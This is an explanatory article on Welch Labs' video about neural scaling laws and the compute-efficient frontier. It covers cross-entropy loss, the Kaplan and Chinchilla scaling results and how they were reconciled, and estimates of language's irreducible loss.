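# Stephen Welch's Welch Labs video on neural scaling laws and the compute-efficient frontier

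## What does the video say, and what does a viewer need to know to follow it?

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's error falls as its size, training data and training computation increase. Welch Labs' YouTube video *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* (2024) explains these laws to students and interested amateurs. The line in the title is the compute-efficient frontier, which marks the lowest error that any model in a family of neural networks reaches for a given amount of training computation. "We don't know why" refers to the lack of an agreed explanation for the line's simple shape.

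### The channel and the date

Stephen Welch runs Welch Labs with a couple of freelancers. He told The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch*, a series about mathematical video channels, that he started in 2014 because he was frustrated with the material then available on neural networks. He made videos on the side for years before going full time, apparently in 2024. He aims to make one video a month, about 20 minutes long, built around a single question and illustrated with hand drawing and computer animation. He makes them for keen high-school students, college students and anyone else with some technical background. He counted the scaling video among those that "came out pretty well".

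The channel also covers astronomy, imaginary numbers and the Manhattan Project, but AI has become one of its main subjects. On July 1, 2024 Welch released Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024), about the image-recognition network that won a major competition in 2012. According to notes on that video, a digit-reading network of the 1990s had about 60,000 adjustable numbers, AlexNet had 60 million and ChatGPT has over a trillion. The scaling video is about what models gain from such growth. Later explainers include Welch Labs' *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer [MLA]* and, from September 2025, Welch Labs' *These Numbers Can Make AI Dangerous [Subliminal Learning]* (2025), on how one model can pick up hidden traits from another model's output. In *The Best Things I Have Found on the Unreasonable Effectiveness*, the economist Brad DeLong recommended three of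 the channel's other videos on how models learn.

The scaling video runs for 24 minutes and 7 seconds. Gunther (2026), in *Does the Efficient Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?*, the slides of a talk to physicists, dates it to September 13, 2024. That fits its place in the channel's list, two full-length videos after AlexNet. The video cannot have been uploaded on December 23, 2025, the date on another website's copy of the description, because Gunther cited the video in March 2025.

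### Tokens, parameters and compute

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary may hold 50,000 tokens or more. To write, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Before training, the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. During training, a computer runs the model on existing text, where the next token is already known. It calculates how wrong each prediction was and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the predictions become good.

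Three quantities describe the scale of this process. Model size, N, is the number of parameters. Dataset size, D, is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations) or petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so compute, model size and data are related by C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which by this formula took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or a little over 3,600 petaflop-days. A builder with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between a larger model trained on less text and a smaller one trained on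 more.

### Measuring how wrong a model is

Training a model means reducing a single number called the loss. Popular accounts often call it the error rate, but it is not the percentage of wrong answers. For language models, the loss is the cross-entropy. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of p, or −ln p. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

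| Probability given to the right token | Cross-entropy | Same quantity in bits | Plain gap, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.99 |

A model's average loss over these three cases would be 1.8, most of it from the one bad prediction. If a model were certain of the right token, its loss would be zero. If it spread its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8, which is roughly the loss of an untrained language model.

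The column in bits uses base-2 logarithms. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* explains that each bit corresponds to one yes-or-no question that would still need to be answered to identify the correct token. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, one question remains.

One viewer's notes show that Welch compares cross-entropy with the simpler L1 loss, which uses the absolute difference between the prediction and the truth (the last column of the table). This difference can't exceed 1, so a model that gave the right token a one-in-a-million chance would score only slightly worse than one that gave it a one-in-a-hundred chance. Their cross-entropy losses are much further apart, at 13.8 and 4.6. There is also a more fundamental reason to use cross-entropy, for which the video's description points to a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*. The probability a model assigns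 to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model with the lowest total cross-entropy is the one that makes the observed text most probable. Statisticians call this way of choosing a model maximum likelihood, and they used it long before neural networks.

### Why a power law looks like a straight line

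A power law is a relation in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. For loss L and compute C it has the form

L = a · C^(−α),

where a is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − α · log C.

This equation gives a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On ordinary axes, the same data form a curve that falls steeply at first and then seems to level off.

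The exponents for language models are small. Gunther's slides give the frontier an exponent of 0.05. At that value, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The straight line on the chart means that each further 11 percent cut takes another tenfold increase in compute. A loss of 4 would fall to 3.57 after one such increase, 3.18 after two and 2.83 after three. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

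The constant a sets the height of the line and α sets its slope, and a better method may change only one of them. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats recent gains from better algorithms as changes only to a. On that view, reaching the same quality takes a third of the resources after a year, but each further improvement still requires multiplying resources by the same factor.

### The argument of the video

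The outline below comes from the video's published description, one viewer's online notes and a blogger's summary. The blogger adds material from elsewhere, such as remarks on a coming shortage of training text, so the outline includes points from the summary only where the notes or the description support them.

Welch begins with training curves, which plot a model's loss against the compute used to train it. The loss falls quickly, then flattens as it nears the minimum for a model of that size. A larger model uses more compute for every token it processes, so its curve lies further to the right, but it flattens at a lower loss. When many such curves share one chart, their lower edges form a boundary called the compute-efficient frontier, which is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each model's curve approaches the frontier and then bends away, and none in the family gets below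 it.

The frontier is one of three related patterns that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. Loss follows a power law in compute, in model size and in dataset size, as long as the other quantities don't limit the model. According to both the notes and the summary, the design of the network matters little, within reason, and the same pattern appears in models of images and video. A laboratory can fit the line to small, cheap models to estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it. The video's example is GPT-3, a large model whose loss was close to the forecast. The video then turns to GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive said cost more than $100 million to train.

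Welch asks whether the line could keep falling forever, so that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The answer depends on how cross-entropy scores next-token prediction. Some text has only one sensible continuation, but most does not. Welch's example is "A neural network is a…", which many different words could complete. Even a perfect model could only give each of these words its correct probability, and it would still incur some loss whichever one appeared. This irreducible loss comes from the entropy of language, meaning its inherent unpredictability.

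In the last third of the video, from about the sixteenth minute, Welch discusses a possible explanation of the power law. He switches from language to a simpler example, MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 pixels high and 28 wide, so 784 brightness values describe it completely. If those values are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in 784-dimensional space.

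Almost every point in that space is an image of static. The real digits lie close together in a small part of the space, with similar ones near each other. Slightly slanting or thickening the stroke of a 7, or lengthening its bar, moves it to a nearby point that is also a 7. There are far fewer than 784 independent ways to vary a digit like this. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The number of independent directions along the surface is its intrinsic dimension, d.

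Welch then explains scaling through the distances between training examples, each of which is a point on the manifold. The model has to fill in the gaps between these points, so more examples mean shorter gaps and smaller errors. The term for this in the notes is "resolution limited scaling." How fast the gaps shrink depends on the manifold's dimension, d, because the same number of points covers a line far more densely than a volume. If the theory is right, the slope of a scaling law reflects the dimension of the data, and Welch ends the argument by asking what the intrinsic dimension of natural language might be. The idea is easy to picture with MNIST but much harder to apply to text, because nobody can list the ways one paragraph can gradually change into another as they can list the ways to bend a 7.

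### An ideal gas law for AI?

The video's description opens with the question "Have we discovered an ideal gas law for AI?" The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

PV = NkT,

where N (here only) is the number of molecules and k is a constant of nature. Its parts came from measurement. In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle found that squeezing a fixed amount of air into half the space doubles its pressure, and later experimenters added the effect of temperature. None of them needed to know what a gas was made of.

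The explanation came in the nineteenth century. A molecule of mass m bouncing at speed v between two walls a distance ℓ apart strikes each wall once every 2ℓ/v seconds. It delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so its average push on the wall is mv²/ℓ. Adding up the pushes of N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure, P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² in that direction. Temperature is a measure of the same motion, with m⟨v²⟩ = kT, so PV = NkT, which is the law that the experimenters had found.

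In the analogy, loss, compute, model size and dataset size correspond to the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and the model's billions of parameters correspond to the molecules. An engineer can predict a model's loss without knowing the value of any one parameter, just as a chemist can predict a gas's pressure without tracking any one molecule. AI would still lack what physicists worked out for gases in the nineteenth century, a derivation of the overall law from the behaviour of the parts. The analogy also allows for scaling laws to fail at extremes, as the ideal gas law does when a gas is very dense or very cold, because the molecules then take up a noticeable share of the space and attract one another.

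A post on X asked whether the frontier was a fundamental law of nature. Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, cited the post alongside the video's "We don't know why" and answered no. He obtained a similar line from a mathematical model of queues in computers, but similar curves are weak evidence that queues and language models work alike.

### The reference list

The description also lists the video's sources, with sixteen references under the main heading. They include OpenAI's two scaling papers of 2020, the reports on GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper on dividing compute between model size and data, and two papers on the theory, one of which derives a scaling law from the dimension of the data manifold. Others give the price and speed of Nvidia's V100 chip, presumably for the cost estimates, or discuss abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models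 grow. Three more links give leaked or estimated details of GPT-4's training, which OpenAI had not published.

Between these groups, Welch Labs lists two 2022 papers under their own heading as ones that "appear to pass the compute efficient frontier". One is about removing less useful training examples, and the other is about adding a short phase of training with a different objective. The video's description therefore qualifies its title, which says that AI can't cross the line.

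## Is there really a line that no model can cross?

No model within a family can cross the compute-efficient frontier, because the frontier is by definition the lowest loss that family reaches at each amount of compute. Models with a different design or training method can cross it, and some have. Researchers discovered that the frontier is nearly straight on logarithmic axes over a very wide range of compute.

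### How to draw the frontier

On a chart of loss against training compute, a larger model's curve lies further to the right but ends lower, so it crosses the curve of a smaller one. For the same compute, the smaller model has the lower loss to the left of the crossing, and the larger model does to the right. The frontier is the line that joins the lowest points at each amount of compute on a chart with curves for many model sizes.

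Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured such a frontier at OpenAI. Their fitted formulas give these approximate values for three sizes of model:

| Parameters | Loss after very long training | Compute at which this size is best (petaflop-days) | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.4 | 0.0013 | 3.7 |
| 100 million | 2.8 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
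| 1 billion | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

With 0.03 petaflop-days of compute, the 100-million-parameter model reaches a loss of about 3.2. The smallest model can't reach that loss however long it trains. The largest eventually could, but this much compute trains it on only about 430 million tokens, a tenth as many as the 100-million-parameter model. Each model size is therefore the best choice only near a particular amount of compute. With that amount, its loss is still roughly a tenth above the level where it would flatten, so the most efficient approach is to stop training early and use the compute saved for a larger model.

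Nothing in the definition of the frontier makes these lowest points fall on a straight line. That part had to come from experiment.

### OpenAI's measurements

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The researchers fitted separate power laws relating loss to model size, dataset size and compute.

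| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16 percent lower | about 9,000 times |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 20 percent lower | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11 percent lower | about a million times |

The trend in compute held over a hundred-million-fold range. The shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

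The published line partly reflects corrections to the raw data. Nearly all the runs used the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters), but the most efficient batch size changes as the loss falls. The raw frontier had an exponent of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the minimum compute each run would have needed with smaller batches, fitted the line again and got 0.050. They also left one-layer networks out of the fit, because the frontier has a visible lump where two-layer networks begin to outperform them.

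OpenAI then tested the trend on much larger models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) plots GPT-3 with seven smaller versions and six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. This is the strongest evidence for the video's straight line, since the forecast was made before GPT-3 was trained.

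*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes DeepMind's next large model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Smaller models in the same family, from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, lay on an approximately straight line of loss against model size, but Gopher was clearly off the line on many sets of test text. Its developers wrote that either Gopher had trained on too little text or the power law was failing at that scale.

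### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that Gopher had indeed trained on too little text, as had GPT-3 and most other large models of the time. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to work out how to divide compute between model size and data:

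- They drew the frontier from training curves, as above, and read off the best model size and number of tokens at 1,500 points along it.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For a given budget, loss plotted against size forms a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones get through too little text. The bottom of the valley marks the best size.
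- They fitted one formula for loss in terms of parameters and tokens, and calculated the best division from it.

The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 by these methods respectively, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Parameters and data should therefore grow in roughly equal proportion. The outlier, 0.46, came from the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later replication attempt, refitted the formula to partly reconstructed data, and the new constants imply 0.51 instead.

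Kaplan and colleagues had put the powers at 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. With a thousand times more compute, the model under their rule would be about 155 times larger but train on only 6.5 times as much text. Under the newer rule, both would grow about 32 times.

DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of The Pile, a varied collection of text. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

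Chinchilla's advantage came only partly from the new division of compute. It also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and these changes helped in tests on smaller models. Because it trained on much more text, it may also have seen more of the test passages before. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison at a smaller scale, training two models with 10²¹ operations each. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, sized by their rule, ended with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model, sized by the older rule.

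Developers now often choose to stay above the frontier. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for Gopher and GPT-3. Many later models go well beyond 20, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run afterwards. The frontier counts only training compute. Moderate departures from it also take little extra compute. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

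### Why the two studies disagreed

Much of the disagreement came from how the researchers counted parameters. A language model starts with an embedding table, which turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count this table because the trends looked cleaner without it. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the table can hold most of a small model's parameters.

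In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) estimated that the table adds about 47,500 × N^(1/3) parameters to a model with N others. A model with a billion other parameters grows by less than 5 percent, one with 10 million doubles in size, and one with a million becomes almost six times as large. Leaving out the table therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

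Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla study's formula to simulate models in OpenAI's size range, leaving out the embeddings. The power for model size came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs twice, getting 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reached a similar answer experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs. They began with a close copy of OpenAI's setup and corrected it step by step. Their starting point corresponds to OpenAI's raw result of 0.88, before the batch-size correction lowered it to 0.73.

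| Setup | Power of compute for model size |
|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start (the warmup) and lower it towards the end (the decay). OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to train on more text than was efficient to get through it, which made their ideal size look smaller than it was. The table shows that the decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, had little influence on the best division of compute.

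These corrections also changed the frontier. A shorter warmup and a tuned optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small scales but made little difference at larger ones. OpenAI's setup had made small models look worse than necessary, but it had also undercounted their compute, which made them look better. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the two errors almost cancelled out, so the loss curve from the copied setup nearly matched the one from the fully corrected setup, even though the two setups led to very different recommendations for model size.

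A measured frontier shows the best loss that one training recipe achieved, and a better recipe may reach a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the frontier bends slightly, so lines fitted to the small models and to the large ones give different forecasts. Porian and colleagues found a bend too, and connected it with the part of the loss that no model can remove.

### Two papers that appear to pass the frontier

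The video's description lists two papers as possible exceptions. Both report large savings, but neither plots loss against compute as the video does.

In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), Tay, Wei and colleagues trained Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM further on a mixture of tasks to produce U-PaLM. For half of the extra training, the model predicted how a passage continues. For the other half, it filled in missing stretches of text, some a few tokens long and others much longer, using the words on both sides of the gap. The extra training used about 1.3 billion tokens, all from PaLM's original training data, and added 0.16 percent to the compute.

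They applied the method to PaLM at several stages of its training and averaged the scores on 26 language tasks. A U-PaLM model that had used about 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations did as well as the finished PaLM, which had used about 2.5 × 10²⁴, more than twice as many. At the end of training, U-PaLM beat PaLM on 21 of the 26 tasks.

The comparison uses task scores because a loss that includes filling gaps can't be compared with one for predicting the next token. U-PaLM therefore passed PaLM's curve of task performance against compute, which is a different line from the one in the video. PaLM was also easy to beat because it had trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio. Tay and colleagues noted that it still had room to improve.

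In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) looked at the amount of data instead. A power law in data suggests that most new examples repeat what a model has already learned. If so, a developer could rank examples by usefulness, discard the redundant ones and train on the rest.

They first analysed this mathematically for a perceptron, a very simple network that sorts inputs into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them. The hardest examples lie closest to the boundary and give the most information about its position. If a developer always keeps the same fraction of examples, choosing the hardest, the error at first falls exponentially as the dataset grows, but then returns to the ordinary power law. To sustain the exponential fall, the developer must keep a smaller fraction as the original dataset grows. When data are scarce, it is better to keep the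 easy examples, because a model needs them to learn the basics.

Experiments on three image datasets, including the large ImageNet, also showed error falling faster than a power law. But error was plotted against the number of examples left after pruning. Someone still has to collect the much larger original set, and ranking it takes compute. Most of the ten ranking methods that Sorscher and colleagues compared worked poorly on ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that methods that score each example separately tend to fail once they discard 70 percent or more of the data, which is where the exponential gains should appear. The results are good evidence that a power law in data is not inevitable, at least for classifying images, but they don't show a language model below the compute frontier.

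### Lowering the line and making it steeper

Lowering the whole line (a smaller constant a) and making it steeper (a larger exponent α) have very different effects in the long run.

A method that halves the compute needed to reach any given loss saves the same factor of two at every budget. If α is 0.05, it lowers the loss at a fixed budget by about 3 percent. Suppose instead that a method raises α from 0.050 to 0.055, and that the old and new lines meet at some small budget. At a million times that budget, the new method needs a quarter of the compute that the old one would need for the same loss. At a trillion times, it needs a sixteenth. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares designs in these terms, using ordinary next-token models, which still follow approximate power laws, as the reference for both the slope and the constant gap.

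*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which kind of improvement has mattered more. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by only a factor of 7.9 at that scale.

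They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformers had a steeper line than the LSTMs, so their advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest target for the loss to 29-fold at a harder one. The main improvements made to transformers since 2017 lowered the line but barely changed its slope, which agrees with Forethought's view of recent progress.

Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the measurements imply a total compute saving of about 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and replacing OpenAI's division of compute with Chinchilla's accounts for another factor of 3.7. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain. The Chinchilla change also saves more at larger scales, although it doesn't simply change the exponent.

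The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in either slope leads to a very large error when the trends are extended to the compute budgets of 2023. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which researchers have studied far less at large scale. The difference in slope is more certain than the size of the total saving.

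One critic objected that the experiments covered only about six improvements, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 combine dozens of others, including networks that use only a small part of their parameters for each token and an optimizer called Muon, which the critic credits with roughly a twofold saving. The omission doesn't undermine the study's account of progress up to 2023, when its period ended, but the results can't show how far newer methods have moved the line. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the choice of training data, which they acknowledge may affect the slope.

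## Can a model's error be driven to zero?

A language model's loss can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The model can still score close to perfect on a test, so the minimum loss doesn't limit its ability. Nobody knows exactly what that minimum is, and researchers disagree about how closely loss tracks what a model can do.

### Why language has a floor

Suppose four tokens are equally likely to come next. A perfect predictor gives each a probability of 25 percent, so its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, whichever token appears. Any other set of probabilities gives a higher average loss. For example, a model that gave one token 70 percent and the others 10 percent each would have a loss of 0.36 when that token appeared and 2.30 otherwise, averaging 1.82.

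The 1.39 is the entropy of the next token. The extra 0.43 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general identity:

loss = H(Y | X) + average KL(P ‖ Q),

where X is the preceding text, Y is the next token, P is the true distribution of Y given X, and Q is the model's. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q matches P. The entropy term H(Y | X) is therefore the irreducible loss.

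A model with the lowest possible error would assign every continuation its true probability. It still couldn't always predict the next token, just as someone who knows a die is fair can't predict the next roll.

### Where the curves flatten

The first broad search for such floors came from OpenAI. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, videos, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They fitted a power law plus a constant:

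L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α,

where L∞ is the irreducible loss and C₀ is a fitted constant. On logarithmic axes this curve starts out nearly straight and bends as it nears L∞. If L∞ is subtracted first, what remains is a straight line.

| Data | Fitted floor per token | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 |
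| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Language (GPT-3 family) | none found | 0.048 |

The flattening was clearest for the smallest images. Their error floor is about 602 nats per image (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. By the fitted formula, getting within one nat takes about 1,900 petaflop-days of compute, roughly half of what GPT-3's training used. For 32 × 32 images, it would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days.

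Language showed no such bend. A pure power law fitted the GPT-3 results, and Henighan and colleagues wrote that they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of text even from the largest models. Language may still have a floor. A pure power law eventually falls below any positive number, so if text has any entropy, the line must bend somewhere beyond the measured range.

Henighan and colleagues interpreted L∞ as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the divergence. This holds only if an unlimited transformer with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. Each mathematics problem has one correct answer, so its entropy should be close to zero. The fitted floor of 0.14 in the mathematics row therefore probably reflects something these models failed to learn from easier problems, rather than entropy.

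### Chinchilla's estimate for text

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues did fit a floor for language. The formula behind their third method of dividing compute is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens, each used once. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

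In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the formula. DeepMind hadn't released its measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The table applies the original constants and the unrounded refitted ones to Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) and Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens).

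| Model and constants | Floor | Limited size | Limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, original | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Gopher, refit | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

With the original constants, the floor accounts for 87 percent of Chinchilla's loss, and unlimited parameters and text would remove only the remaining 0.25. Ten times the compute, divided equally between size and data, would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, a cut of 4 percent, compared with 11 percent under OpenAI's straight line. The Gopher rows show how much a shortage of text limited that model, since even an infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would have had a loss only 0.05 lower.

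The original constants were off for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at typical dataset sizes. The two fits give nearly the same loss for the models DeepMind trained, but different estimates of how much of that loss more text could remove.

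### How uncertain the floor is

No one has trained a model that reaches the floor, so researchers estimate E by extending a curve beyond the data. Over the range they can measure, a low floor approached slowly looks much like a higher floor approached faster. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative constants that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fitting method did. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in each set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Improved fitting software would remove only some of this ambiguity. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

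The number also depends on the text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, the formula for GPT-3's family gives a loss of about 1.73 at GPT-3's compute, which is below the refitted floor of 1.82. The two figures don't conflict, because the two teams used different text and different tokenizers. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one.

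*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) shows both effects in a related quantity, the loss a fixed model would approach if it could read more and more preceding text. For one model, the fitted limit was 2.20 nats per token on Wikipedia and 3.28 on poetry. Among four models tested on the same web text, the one with the highest limit per token (2.70 nats) had the lowest limit per character (0.71 bits).

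Measuring in bits per byte of text avoids the tokenizer problem. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models and estimates the floor of one test collection at 0.593 bits per byte, with up to 512 bytes of context. The best model tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The true floor can't be above that, but it could be below 0.593.

More context can lower the floor. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and concluded that their guesses stopped improving after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models. On web text, predictions kept improving out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Only poetry seemed to reach a plateau. The results are consistent with an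 old conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as the context grows without limit. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), however, entropy estimates converge so slowly that finite texts can't settle the question. The floor is well above zero for the few thousand tokens of context in a typical training run.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

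Uncertainty about the floor matters less for forecasts that extrapolate less far. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant and made the forecast shortly after training began, using none of GPT-4's own results. The forecast was very accurate when tested on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI published the chart with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so outsiders can't work out the actual scale.

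The developers also forecast GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models almost never solved them, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Within a group, the average of −log(pass rate) fell approximately as a power law in compute. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. Forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest problems.

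Performance on some tasks didn't follow a trend that could be extrapolated to larger models. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models scored near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, but PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better. A chart of loss would not have shown that either jump was coming.

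Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributed sudden jumps in ability to the way answers were scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, its expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

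Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the cross-entropy of the correct answers improved while the scores stayed flat. They pointed out that this improvement didn't explain why the scores jumped or predict when they would.

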